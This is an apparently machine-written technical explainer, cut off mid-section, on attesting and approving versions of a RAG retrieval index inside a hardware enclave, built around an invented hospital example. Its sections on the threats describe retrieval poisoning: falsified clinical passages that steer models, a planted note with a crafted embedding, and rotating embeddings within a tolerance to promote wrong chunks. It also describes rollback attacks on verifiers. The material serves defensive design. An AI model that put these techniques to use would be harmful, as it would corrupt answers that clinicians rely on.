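# Approving versions of the retrieval index used by an attested AI service

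## Why a retrieval index is hard to attest

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. The collection, or corpus, can contain material the model never saw in training, and its owner can revise it without retraining the model. Some RAG services run inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what it loaded into the enclave, and someone elsewhere can check that statement. This works well for program code but much less well for the search index from which a RAG service takes its passages. The index may change every hour, outsiders are often not allowed to read it, and it usually reaches the enclave after start-up, when the hardware has finished measuring what it loaded.

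### From documents to an answer

The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a RAG service into two phases, offline indexing and online answering. In the offline phase, the operator gathers documents and cuts them into chunks, the passages that the service will later look up. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Software then builds the index, a data structure for finding the embeddings nearest to a given point. Comparing a question with every embedding takes too long in a large corpus, so most indexes use approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search, which finds most of the closest embeddings but sometimes misses one. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a design in which the index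 groups embeddings around central points, and a search opens only the few groups whose central points are nearest to the question.

Online, a user's question arrives and the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers q. The index returns the k chunks whose embeddings v score highest against q, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them widens. Some services let a second model reorder the hits. The service then copies the text of the chosen chunks into the prompt alongside the question, and the language model answers from both. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) points out that the quality and safety of the answer depend on which chunks come back, and that the index chooses them using only embeddings. The text of a chunk is not used until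 the index has picked it.

Anyone who vouches for a version of the index has to vouch for its texts, embeddings and search structure together. A frozen version of all three is called a snapshot.

In an invented example, a hospital runs a medical-guidance service that clinics query over the network. Its corpus holds 2^20 (1,048,576) chunks of guidelines, dosing tables and internal protocols. Each chunk's embedding has 1,024 32-bit numbers and takes up 4 KiB (2^12 bytes), so the embeddings of the whole corpus take up 2^20 × 2^12 = 2^32 bytes, or 4 GiB. About 1,000 chunks, just under 0.1% of the total, change on an ordinary day. The verifier, the party that checks the service's attestation, is outside the hospital and is not allowed to read the corpus.

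### What the hardware signs

The usual names for the parties to attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), RFC 9334. The attester is the system under examination, here the hospital's enclave. It produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. An endorser, typically the chip's maker, vouches that the attester can produce evidence securely. A reference value provider, typically the software's maker, supplies the expected values. The verifier compares the evidence with these reference values under an appraisal policy and passes its result to the relying party, for instance a clinic, which applies its own policy to decide whether to send its question.

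A policy can require a claim to equal a reference value, fall within a range, belong to a set of accepted values or agree with another claim. Being able to accept a set of values matters for an index because yesterday's snapshot and today's may both be acceptable during a changeover.

The central claim in the evidence is the measurement, a hash of what the hardware loaded. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's version for whole virtual machines computes it. A security processor on the chip installs the machine's initial memory page by page, and for each page it hashes a record that contains the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, the page's address, its type and its permissions:

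d_i = H(d_{i−1}, H(page_i), address_i, type_i, permissions_i)

Because each step takes in the previous digest, changing a single byte or the loading order changes the final value. The processor signs a report containing that value with a key that traces back to AMD's certificates. The software inside the enclave can include 64 bytes of arbitrary data in the report. Including a nonce, an unpredictable number from the verifier, shows that the report is not a replay. Including the hash of the software's connection key shows that the client's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.

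The launch measurement ends when the machine starts, so it doesn't cover file systems the machine mounts from disk, code it downloads or changes in its running state. Often it doesn't cover the operating system either. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a review of the large cloud providers' offerings, reports that AMD's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware unless the provider adds a mechanism that includes hashes of the kernel and its start-up files. Such details might matter to a hospital because, as the review also reports, gematik, a German certification body for health systems, requires enclaves for electronic patient records.

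Data that arrives after launch can still be recorded. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has four registers that software can extend after launch, and a Linux subsystem can log a hash of each file the machine opens, as *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes. The hospital's enclave could hash its snapshot and place the hash in the evidence. The hardware part of the problem is therefore solvable, but it is harder to find something for the verifier to compare the hash with.

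In hardware attestation, a matching measurement establishes only the image's identity. If someone hid a backdoor in the image before launch, the report will still carry the correct measurement of that image, as Asad and colleagues point out. AI governance writers sometimes use "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, applies it to assurances about a model's fairness, robustness or performance.

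### How an index differs from code

For code, the verifier can compute the reference value itself if the source is open and the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes. It compiles the program, computes the digest and compares it with the attested one. It can also read the source. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an enclave that relays traffic between AI agents and model providers, and kept the part that clients must trust to 851 lines. When they planted ten violations of its security rules in the code, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This was a small pilot on a small program, but it shows that code can be examined before a verifier accepts its digest.

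Model weights are harder to understand than code, but like code, they stay fixed. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the digest for every inference, so a verifier needs one reference value per model.

Every update changes the hash of the hospital's index, so daily updates produce 365 hashes a year and hourly updates produce 8,760. A person who spent one minute on each chunk would need about 17,500 hours, or roughly ten working years, to review the first snapshot, and then nearly 17 hours to review each day's changes. Nobody will review a corpus the way an auditor reviews 851 lines, so any workable rule has to accept most of the bytes on some basis other than a fresh human reading.

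Even a verifier that has every document may not get the hospital's hash when it rebuilds the snapshot, unless both sides have fixed a computation that gives identical bits. Computers round the results of floating-point additions, so the sum depends on the order in which a program adds the terms, and that order varies with batch size, thread count, software kernels and hardware. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that common ways of running embedding models do not reproduce their output bit for bit across batch sizes or processor architectures. A difference in the last bit of one embedding does not harm the search, but it changes the snapshot's hash.

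The verifier in the example has none of the documents. Imamura writes that, for any private artefact, a verifier can confirm only that something with a given digest is running in the enclave, so it has to trust whoever supplied the digest. Proprietary code has long raised the same problem, and a closed program with weekly releases leaves the verifier in much the same position as an index does. But a software vendor can let an auditor inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement and use the result for months, while an audit of the hospital's corpus on Monday covers a version that the service no longer uses on Tuesday.

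*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes a typical single-agent deployment in which the language model and the code that requests passages sit inside the attested boundary, while the retrieval system and its storage remain outside or only partly covered. Evidence about the enclave then covers the software that reads the passages but does not establish where they came from.

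### Why "only data" still needs approval

One could argue that the attestation remains valid whatever the index contains, because the measured program doesn't change. The program takes passages from the index as input, just as it takes questions, and no one expects a verifier to approve questions.

In ordinary software, the code is separate from the data and determines what the program does with it. Forough and colleagues argue that systems built on language models lack this separation, because text that enters the prompt can redirect what the system does. Retrieved passages are also harder for the user to account for than a question. Users know what they asked and can judge the answer with that in mind, but the user of the medical service did not write the passages and may never see them.

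In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) measured how far supplied passages steer a model. They took 203 clinical questions and reports of the trials that answer them, replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unsuitable medicine, a household object or a poison, and gave the results to nine models. Without the trial reports, the models at least sometimes answered that the matter was uncertain. With the falsified reports in the prompt, they mostly reasoned as though the treatment were genuine, even when it was mustard gas. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the false treatments raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Five of the nine models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and none is a current flagship, so today's models may accept false treatments less often. However, the researchers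 saw no improvement with size, and they note that fidelity to the supplied text is normally desirable.

A harmful change can also leave the words of existing documents untouched. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added an editorial note that would pass a content review and gave it an embedding chosen to bring it into the prompt. On a small offline device with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39. The altered embeddings passed a check that recomputed them and tolerated moderate deviations. Apart from poisoned documents, which attack through the text itself, someone who read only the corpus would have found nothing wrong with it.

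A model can still give a wrong answer when the index is good. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions of medical recommendations from 275 lines of guidelines and gave the updated guidance to 14 models. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully applied it in only 58.5%. Even for the strongest model, the gap between recognising and fully applying revisions was 20.1 percentage points. Approving an index therefore controls what the model receives. This removes one cause of wrong answers, a large one for a hospital, but does not reduce the model's own mistakes.

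### Four questions

"The index is approved" sounds like a single statement, but a client who relies on it needs the answers to four questions:

- Which bytes are these?
- Who accepted them?
- Are they current?
- Did this answer use them?

A hash identifies an exact set of bytes. For a snapshot, this hash is the snapshot root, usually a Merkle root, which is the top of a tree of hashes over all the parts. If two parties hold the same root for the same agreed format, they are for practical purposes referring to the same texts, embeddings and search structure. The root does not show whether the content is correct, such as the dose in a given table.

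Accepting an index requires an approver, a person or body willing to sign it. For code, the software's maker normally acts as the reference value provider. For a private index, the only party that has read the corpus is often the operator, whose conduct the attestation was supposed to check, so the operator's signature adds nothing to the trust the client already had in it. A signature also only binds bytes to a key, so it remains valid even when the signed embeddings do not match their texts, the case Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study.

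Suppose the hospital withdraws a faulty dosing table at nine in the morning, but at noon the service still answers from the eight o'clock snapshot. That snapshot has a known root and a genuine signature from the approver. A nonce will not expose the fault, because it proves only that the enclave signed its evidence recently. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a claim may be much older than the signature over them, and that the signer has to make sure they still hold. At noon the enclave can truthfully report that it holds the eight o'clock snapshot, but checking whether that snapshot is current requires a separate source of information about which one should be in force.

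The last question is whether the answer on a clinician's screen came from the approved snapshot of the index. Qiu and colleagues observe that clients of a search service see only a short list of results, from which they can hardly tell whether the operator cut the search short, favoured some items or used an old snapshot. Users of a RAG service may see only the finished prose. Qiu and colleagues offer a cryptographic proof that a list of results follows from a committed snapshot by an agreed search procedure, but they leave the surrounding application to decide which snapshot is current and authorised. A clinic could therefore hold a valid proof that its passages came from a snapshot the hospital withdrew last month. It is also possible for the approved snapshot to sit in the enclave, correctly signed and up to date, while the service takes its passages from somewhere else.

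## Committing to one snapshot with a Merkle root

A Merkle tree lets the hospital identify its snapshot with a root as short as a file hash, and prove that one chunk belongs to the snapshot by sending only that chunk and a few hundred bytes of other hashes. If the hospital instead hashed the whole snapshot as one large file, a clinic that wanted to check a single dosing table would need the entire file, including about a million chunks it may not be allowed to read.

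### Building the tree and checking a proof

Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour (2026), in *VERISBOM*, use Merkle trees to prove facts about confidential lists of software components, and they give the standard construction. The builder takes an ordered list of values v_0, v_1, … and hashes each one to make a leaf. It then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this level by level until a single hash, the root, remains:

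leaf_i = H_leaf(v_i)

parent = H_node(left ‖ right)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. H_leaf and H_node can be the same hash function with a different first byte added to the input. Without such a difference, an attacker could present two joined node hashes from the middle of the tree as a 64-byte chunk.

The hospital has 2^20 chunks, so its tree has 20 levels above the leaves. An inclusion proof for one chunk consists of the chunk's position and, for each level, the sibling hash that the clinic needs in order to compute the next parent. The clinic checks it as follows:

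1. Hash the chunk to get its leaf, x.
2. Join x to the first sibling, on the left or right as the chunk's position dictates, and hash the pair to get a new x.
3. Do the same with each of the other 19 siblings.
4. Accept the proof if the final x equals the root.

A proof of twenty 32-byte hashes takes up 640 bytes. If the hospital had instead linked its chunks in a single chain of hashes, the proof would grow in proportion to the number of chunks. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this difference as a reason for keeping records of chatbot conversations under Merkle roots.

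The tree is useful because it is position-binding, which means that nobody can feasibly produce valid proofs for two different values at the same position under the same root. If someone did, the clinic could trace both computations back from the shared root and find a step where different inputs gave the same output. That would be a collision in the hash function, and nobody has found one for a function such as SHA-256. The hospital could still build a second tree with different contents and a different root.

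When a leaf changes, the builder needs to recompute only the hashes on its path to the root, as Xing and colleagues point out. Each path has 20 node hashes, so the hospital's 1,000 daily changes would require 20,000 if no paths overlapped. Because paths share nodes near the root, the maximum is 11,023, compared with 1,048,575 for a full rebuild. This saving depends on each new chunk taking the position of the one it replaces. Inserting a chunk at the front of the list would shift every other chunk by one place and change nearly the whole tree. A full rebuild would still be practical for the hospital, since a current processor computes a million short hashes in roughly a second. The saving matters more for a far larger corpus, or for hash functions designed for use inside cryptographic proofs, which are slower on ordinary processors.

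### What to put in a leaf

A Merkle root commits only to the data the builder hashed. If the leaves contain only document identifiers, such as "dosing-table-0417", the hospital can change 5 mg to 50 mg in that table without changing the root. Hashing only file names, database keys or web addresses has the same weakness.

| Field in the leaf | What the root then fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
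| Identifier | Which entries exist | Every word of their text |
| Text | The exact words the model may receive | Their origin, and whether a search will find them |
| Source record | The origin the builder claims | Whether the claim is true |
| Embedding | Where the chunk lies in the search space | Whether the embedding matches the text |
| Embedding-model version and settings | The method the builder claims | Whether the builder used it |

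The snapshot should also record the embedding model's version, which doesn't change the texts but does affect which ones are retrieved. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) compared three embedding models on the same 5,000 documents and 100 queries, using exhaustive search so that approximation could not affect the results. On average, any two models had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents in common. Results would be even worse if a service embedded its questions with one model and its chunks with another, because the vectors would not be comparable. One version entry for the whole snapshot is enough if every chunk uses the same model. A hospital that moves to a new model gradually needs the version in every leaf.

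The builder also has to encode the fields so that it is clear where each one ends. Joined without separators, the source "WHO1" with the text "0 mg" gives the same bytes as the source "WHO" with the text "10 mg". Writing each field's length before it prevents this.

Committing to the search structure separately is usually simpler than including it in the leaves. In a graph index, for example, each chunk has links to its neighbours, and the search follows these links to find chunks close to the question. If each leaf contained its chunk's links, adding one chunk would change the leaves of all the chunks that now link to it.

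### One hash or several roots

A single hash of the index file covers every byte, including fields nobody thought to list, such as markers for deleted entries. But it cannot show what changed. If the hospital upgrades its search software and rebuilds the index from the same texts, the hash changes, just as it would if someone had rewritten the dosing tables.

With separate roots, the hospital can show that only the index has changed:

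snapshot root = H(root_corpus ‖ root_embeddings ‖ root_index ‖ settings)

Here "settings" is a hash of the embedding model, the rule for cutting documents into chunks and the index parameters. The software upgrade leaves root_corpus unchanged, so a pharmacist who accepted the texts does not have to review them again. The clinic's proof for one chunk grows from 640 to 736 bytes because it now includes the three other inputs to the final hash.

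The final hash is necessary because, if the hospital published its roots separately, a service could combine Tuesday's texts with Monday's embeddings. Both would have genuine approvals, but the search would choose among Tuesday's passages based on Monday's text. The trees also need a common order, so that position 5,000 means the same chunk in both the corpus and the embeddings. The index can remain an ordinary file with an ordinary hash, since a clinic has little use for a proof about one link in a graph, but anyone checking the file has to read all of it.

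### V3DB's commitment, formula by formula

In V3DB, Qiu and colleagues combine the search structure with the tree. Their index keeps one list for each central point, or centroid, and stores a compressed code for each embedding. To make the code, the builder subtracts the centroid from the embedding and cuts the result into M blocks. It then replaces each block with the number of the closest match in a codebook of K standard blocks, called codewords. With M = 64 and K = 256, each of the hospital's embeddings would shrink from 4,096 bytes to 64.

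The lists come out with different lengths, but V3DB's proofs require a fixed shape. The builder therefore moves entries from overfull lists to the nearest lists that have room, and pads every list to exactly n slots. It then hashes each slot j of each list i:

hash_{i,j} = Hash(i, j, f_{i,j}, item_{i,j}, code_{i,j})

The flag f is 1 for a real entry and 0 for padding, and "item" is a payload that the application chooses. Because i and j are among the inputs, nobody can move an entry to another slot without changing its hash. A small Merkle tree over each list gives the list root:

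root_i = MerkleTree(hash_{i,0}, …, hash_{i,n−1})

The next formula ties the list to its centroid μ_i:

hash_i = Hash(i, μ_i, root_i)

Without this step, an operator could leave every list untouched and move the centroids, so that searches opened the wrong lists. A second Merkle tree over all the lists gives the layout root:

root_mk = MerkleTree(hash_0, hash_1, …)

Finally, the builder hashes all the codewords in a fixed order to get the codebook digest, root_cb. The codes are only numbers from 0 to K − 1, so a different codebook would change their meanings. The codebook has its own digest because it doesn't change after training. The published commitment is the pair (root_mk, root_cb).

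The leaves omit several things that a hospital would want. They contain the compressed code but not the full embedding, so an auditor can't use them to check the compression. They also have no field for a source or for the embedding-model version. Qiu and colleagues treat the question's embedding as given and leave proving how it was produced to other work. The leaves contain the text only if the operator puts it in the payload. If the payload is an identifier, the dosing-table-0417 problem returns, and a valid V3DB proof of a search result (described in a later section) would establish only that the search returned that identifier. The hospital can fix this by making the payload the text itself, or a hash of the text and its source record.

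After an update, the operator repeats the balancing and padding and publishes a new commitment. Balancing may move chunks from one list to another, so changing 1,000 documents can alter more than 1,000 slots, and the update may take more work than it would with a plain tree.

### Why two builds of the same documents differ

Suppose the hospital lets an auditor read all its documents, and the auditor tries to check the root by rebuilding the snapshot. The auditor's build can differ from the hospital's before any embeddings are computed. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, processed public documents on blood glucose meters, some of which were scans. When the text-recognition software ran in its ordinary mode and handled 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of the 42 documents that needed text recognition,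 but for none of the 294 that already contained machine-readable text.

Embeddings of the same text can differ when the computing configuration changes. Wang and Tallent ran three models in four number formats, five times each, without otherwise changing the configuration. Every repetition within a format gave identical embeddings, and settings meant to force deterministic behaviour made no difference to the output. The embeddings did change slightly between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis varied the batch size and the processor, and found differences. *Valori* (2025) reports that when the same text was embedded on two types of processor, x86 and ARM, all five of the numbers inspected differed in their bits, although the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was above 0.9999. An auditor using another machine, or the same machine under a different load, may therefore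 get embeddings that don't match the originals exactly.

Two sides with the same embeddings can still build different indexes. Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW), a widely used type of graph index, inserts embeddings one at a time and links each to neighbours already present. It assigns embeddings to levels at random, so the builder has to record the random seed. The order of insertion also shapes the graph, and *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) showed that it can affect how many of the true neighbours a search finds. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), Martinico, Nardini and colleagues found that inserting one text collection's embeddings in random order instead of file order raised the share of the true top ten that a search found by an average of 1.98 percentage points.

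To save time, most software inserts many embeddings in parallel, using locks to stop two threads from editing the same list of links at once. Martinico and colleagues explain that the finished graph depends on which thread gets a lock first, which varies with timing. Two builds with the same seed and insertion order can therefore differ, even on the same computer.

Wang and Tallent built several types of index five times from stored embeddings, with seeds and thread counts fixed, and got identical search results. However, they compared rankings and not the bytes of the index, and two different graphs can return the same ten passages. The same index file can also give different results. In tests of *MonaVec* (2026), a search library for small devices, the developers loaded one index file on both x86 and ARM processors. At first, only 53% of 1,000 queries returned the same top ten on both.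 After a bug fix, all of them did. The file and its hash were the same throughout, so a root must be paired with a measurement of the search software.

### Rebuilding exactly

An auditor can still reproduce the hospital's root if both sides control each stage. Suzuki did this for a whole pipeline, from text extraction to the model's written assessment, using serving software whose output does not depend on how it batches requests. In tests on 337 documents, Suzuki interrupted runs, reversed the document order, varied how many documents the system processed at once, and moved to another machine with the same model of graphics processor. The hashes matched at every stage, and adding a document and then deleting it restored the database byte for byte. But outputs changed on another model of graphics processor, so the recorded settings should include the hardware. Suzuki's pipeline also scored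 every eligible chunk exactly, which avoids the difficulties of building a graph but would be slower on a corpus the size of the hospital's.

Some graph builders for large corpora now avoid the timing problem. *ParlayANN* (2023) adds embeddings in batches, and each new embedding searches a frozen copy of the graph, so the order in which threads finish doesn't matter. kANNolo, the library by Martinico and colleagues, refines this method by sorting the new links into a fixed order before merging them. Given the same data, parameters and seed, it produces byte-identical indexes on the same type of machine. This slows the build little, if at all. On a standard collection of a million embeddings, kANNolo built its graph in 25.56 seconds, compared with 25.63 for the usual reference software, with no meaningful difference in accuracy.

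Rubel, Gottesbüren and colleagues (2026), in *PiPNN*, remove another source of variation, the order in which candidate links arrive. When their software chooses the links for an embedding, it uses random planes to group the candidates by direction and keeps the nearest candidate in each group. If the list is full, it drops the farthest. They prove that the final list doesn't depend on the order of arrival if the planes are the same. The software also builds indexes of a billion embeddings in under 20 minutes on one machine, fast enough for an auditor to rebuild the hospital's index routinely.

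### When the embeddings do not match exactly

If the auditor has different hardware, it may be tempting to accept any embedding that is close to a recomputed one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much room this gives a dishonest builder. Suppose the auditor accepts embeddings whose cosine similarity to the recomputed ones is at least τ. The builder can then rotate any embedding by an angle of up to

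α = arccos τ

For a given question, let θ_g be the angle between the question and the right chunk, and θ_c the angle to the closest wrong one. The builder can bring the wrong chunk to the top of the results if

θ_c − θ_g < α

The questions at risk are therefore those whose margin, θ_c − θ_g, is smaller than α. Even a threshold of 0.999 allows a rotation of about 2.6 degrees.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found small margins in five corpora with two embedding models. A tolerance just wide enough for rounding noise left up to 5.5% of questions exposed. Removing exact duplicates lowered the maximum for any corpus to 1.2%. When they widened the tolerance to cover the difference between 8-bit and 32-bit versions of one small model, 98% to 100% of questions were exposed. An auditor would need the wider tolerance to accept honest embeddings from a compressed model. Actual harm would be lower, because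 these percentages are shares of questions that a builder could attack one at a time, and because at the narrowest tolerances the chunk that replaces the right one is often a near-copy of it.

Their alternative is for the auditor to compute a compressed code from the text and require the stored code to match. Rounding noise matters only where a value lies close to the border between two codes, so the auditor marks those places and accepts the neighbouring code there. The auditor then overwrites the stored codes with its own, so the builder cannot choose between neighbouring codes. In their samples, this check accepted every honestly computed embedding on three kinds of machine. They leave graph indexes and lists grouped around centroids, such as V3DB's, to future work.

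Because of the overwriting, the hospital should approve the root computed afterwards. Separate roots allow the audit to be done in two stages. The auditor first checks the codes against the texts, then treats the accepted codes as fixed input and rebuilds only the index with a deterministic builder. None of this helps the outside verifier, who has no documents to rebuild from.

### An index that depends only on its contents

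With a deterministic builder, an auditor can reproduce an index that was built from scratch. But many services update an existing index in place, and to reproduce that index the auditor needs the original data and every later change in order, not just the current documents. A history-independent structure removes this requirement because its shape depends only on its current contents.

DoltHub's *Version-Controlled Vector Indexes* describes such a structure, built for a database that keeps versions of its tables as programmers do with code. The software hashes each embedding and places all the embeddings at the bottom level of a tree. Those whose hashes start with at least eight zero bits, about one in 256, also appear one level up as representatives, those with at least sixteen also appear two levels up, and so on. Working from the top down, the software assigns each embedding to the nearest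 representative in its part of the tree. Each node contains the hashes of its children, so the search structure is itself a Merkle tree, and two databases with the same embeddings have the same root, whatever edits produced them. Nodes that an update doesn't change keep their hashes, so successive versions can share them in storage.

The hospital's tree would have about 4,096 nodes at the bottom, 16 above them and one at the top. Replacing 1,000 chunks removes 1,000 embeddings and inserts 1,000 others. Nearly all of these 2,000 operations rebuild a single bottom node and rehash the nodes above it. About eight a day would involve a representative and rebuild a middle node with its 256 or so children. Roughly once a month, an operation would reach the top node and force a complete rebuild. DoltHub concedes that the worst case is bad but considers it acceptable because users seldom have to wait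 for an index update.

DoltHub released this as an alpha version and called it too slow to recommend for production, mainly because of how the database stored and read embeddings. The design also doesn't protect against differences in the embeddings. Changing one bit of an embedding changes its hash and possibly its level in the tree, so the auditor still needs bit-identical embeddings or has to take the hospital's as given.

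### Proving that a chunk is absent

After withdrawing the faulty dosing table, the hospital may want to prove that the table is no longer in the snapshot. A single inclusion proof cannot show this, but two can if the builder sorts the leaves in ascending order of a key, computed by hashing each chunk's text alone. To show that the withdrawn table, with key x, is absent, the hospital reveals two neighbouring leaves, one with a key below x and one with a key above it, and gives an inclusion proof for each. If the table were in the tree, it would have to lie between those two leaves, but they are adjacent. At 640 bytes each, the two proofs take up at most 1,280 bytes.

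The argument depends on the whole tree being in order, which the root does not prove. A dishonest builder could put the withdrawn table out of sequence at the far end, so someone with access to all the keys has to check the order before the root is approved. A sparse Merkle tree avoids the need for this check by deriving each chunk's position from its key, so a chunk is absent if its position is empty. A misplaced copy would fail any later inclusion check that also derived the position from the text. A sorted list also usually needs a full rebuild after each update, because new keys can land anywhere in the order and shift the leaves after them.

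Xing and colleagues handle deletion in another way that would suit the hospital. When a user deletes a conversation, their system keeps the leaf but replaces the conversation with a deletion record. A clinic could then see an explicit withdrawal where the dosing table used to be, though the same text might still be stored at another position.

Both kinds of absence proof exclude only an exact sequence of bytes. A reworded sentence, an extra space or a chunk boundary one word further on gives a new key. The hospital can remove trivial variants by standardising spaces and capitals before it hashes the text, but no hash will detect a paraphrase that repeats the wrong dose. Sorting by source document lets the hospital exclude more text at once, by showing that no leaf is labelled as coming from version 3 of a guideline, but that proof misses any passage copied in under a different label.

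### Why leaves need salt

An inclusion proof reveals information about chunks the clinic did not request, because the lowest sibling in the proof is the hash of the neighbouring leaf. If the clinic suspects that the neighbour reads "The maximum daily dose is N mg" for some drug, it can hash that sentence for every N from 1 to 5,000 in a fraction of a second and see which hash matches. Siblings higher up are safer because each covers several chunks, and the clinic would have to guess all of them at once. Including an embedding in the leaf makes guessing harder, since the clinic would also need to reproduce the embedding's exact bits, but this does not protect against someone with the same model and hardware.

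The remedy is to add a salt, a random string r_i that is different for each leaf:

leaf_i = H_leaf(r_i ‖ v_i)

The hospital sends the salt r_i along with the chunk it discloses and keeps the other salts secret. Because every leaf includes 16 random bytes, the recipient can no longer check a guess at the neighbour's text against its hash. The hospital does not have to store a million salts, because it can compute each one from a secret key, the chunk's position and the snapshot's version number. An auditor also needs that key to reproduce the root.

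If the hospital leaves out the version number, an unchanged chunk keeps the same leaf hash from day to day, and updates still take little computation. But a clinic that collects proofs over several weeks can see which neighbouring parts of the corpus changed and when. Fresh salts hide this but require the hospital to rehash every leaf.

V3DB does not salt its slot hash. Its proofs keep the Merkle paths hidden, so the verifier never sees a sibling hash. An operator who used the same commitment for ordinary inclusion proofs would have to put a salt in the payload.

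Absence proofs are harder to protect because they reveal the keys of two neighbouring chunks, and those keys are plain hashes of the chunks' texts. The hospital can instead compute the keys with a verifiable random function, whose output only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The clinic can then no longer test guesses by itself, but it also can't compute the key of the withdrawn table, so it has to ask the hospital for that key and a proof that it is correct.

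## Approving, replacing and withdrawing snapshots

A snapshot root becomes a reference value when an approver signs it and the verifier's policy accepts that approver's signature. The verifier could instead store each root directly, as it does a program's hash, but it would then need a new value every hour. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for a verifier that downloads and runs pieces of checking code. That verifier reports each piece's hash and, when available, its signer's public key, so a policy can specify either. Specifying the key is more practical for an index that changes hourly. The index's verifier then stores a few keys and a rule, and the approvers send out a signed record with every new root.

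### The manifest and the acceptance rule

Qiu and colleagues, whose V3DB commitment identifies a snapshot without endorsing it, suggest that the data's owner or a trusted index builder supply the endorsement in a signed manifest. The hospital's manifest might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Index | hospital-guidance | Prevents reuse of a manifest from another index |
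| Version | 4813 | Puts snapshots in order |
| Snapshot root | 9f3c…a2 | Fixes the texts, embeddings and search structure |
| Predecessor | Hash of manifest 4812 | Exposes gaps and forks in the history |
| Expiry | 24 hours after signing | Limits how long a forgotten snapshot stays usable |
| Embedding model | Name, version, hash of weights | Lets the enclave embed questions with the same model |
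| Builder | Measurement of the build software | Records which program made the index |
| Signatures | Two of three approvers | Makes one stolen key insufficient |

The three approvers could be the hospital's chief pharmacist, a regional medicines committee and an outside auditor. Any two of them include at least one from outside the hospital, which matters because the operator's signature adds no trust. The builder field is only a claim by the signers unless an enclave built the index and attested to it.

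A 24-hour expiry is too long for withdrawing a faulty dosing table. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates through servers that clients don't trust, handles this with a second, much smaller signed file. An automated process re-signs this file at short intervals with a key on a networked machine, while the more important keys stay offline. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the two files are separate partly because the networked key is at greater risk and partly because clients download the small file very often.

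Call the hospital's version of this file the status statement. It contains the current version number, the hash of the current manifest, and the floor, which is the lowest version still acceptable. It expires after 15 minutes. The verifier can then apply this rule:

```
accept(report, manifest, status, receipt):
    now = verifier's own clock
    require report is genuine, fresh and from approved code
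    require two different approver keys signed manifest
    require the status key signed status
    require now < status.expires
    floor = max(saved_floor, status.floor)
    require manifest.version >= floor
    require now < manifest.expires
    require receipt proves manifest is in the public log
    require report.root == manifest.root
    saved_floor = floor
    return ACCEPT
```

The verifier uses its own clock because the operator may be able to change the time inside the enclave. It counts different keys, not signatures, so signing twice with the same key counts as one approval.

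Someone who steals the status key still can't get a snapshot accepted without the approvers' signatures. But the thief can either keep the floor low, which leaves withdrawn snapshots usable until their manifests expire, or raise it so far that verifiers reject every real version. The Update Framework calls the second a fast-forward attack. Its clients recover by deleting their stored version data when the project replaces the key, and the hospital's verifiers could reset saved_floor the same way.

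Such rules are short, but programmers still get them wrong. According to Vulners' *GHSA 66X3 6CW3 V5GJ*, an advisory rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, the Go implementation of the framework did not check most of its metadata files correctly for rollback. An attacker could make clients install older software than they already had on record. Before relying on a verifier, the hospital should therefore test that it rejects an old manifest with genuine signatures.

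### Where the enclave reports the root

The rule compares the manifest's root with one reported by the enclave. The enclave can report it in three places, which differ mainly in the work that each update causes:

| Place | Work at each hourly update | What the verifier has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Build a new image and restart every replica | A new measurement covering code and data |
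| Runtime register | Extend the register and issue a new hardware report | Every root loaded since start-up, in order |
| Statement signed by an attested key | Sign one short message | One signature, plus the report that vouches for the key |

To use the launch measurement, the hospital has to build the root into the enclave's image and restart each replica, or running copy of the service, 24 times a day. Code and data then share one hash, so a new measurement doesn't show whether the code has changed as well. On SGX, Intel's older technology, an enclave can encrypt its stored data under a key derived from its launch measurement (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, *TEE-based Key-Value Stores*, 2025). The ten o'clock enclave could not read secrets that the nine o'clock enclave had stored this way. Deriving the key from the software signer's identity avoids this problem, but then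 any enclave by the same signer can read the data.

A runtime register accumulates hashes:

register_new = H(register_old ‖ root)

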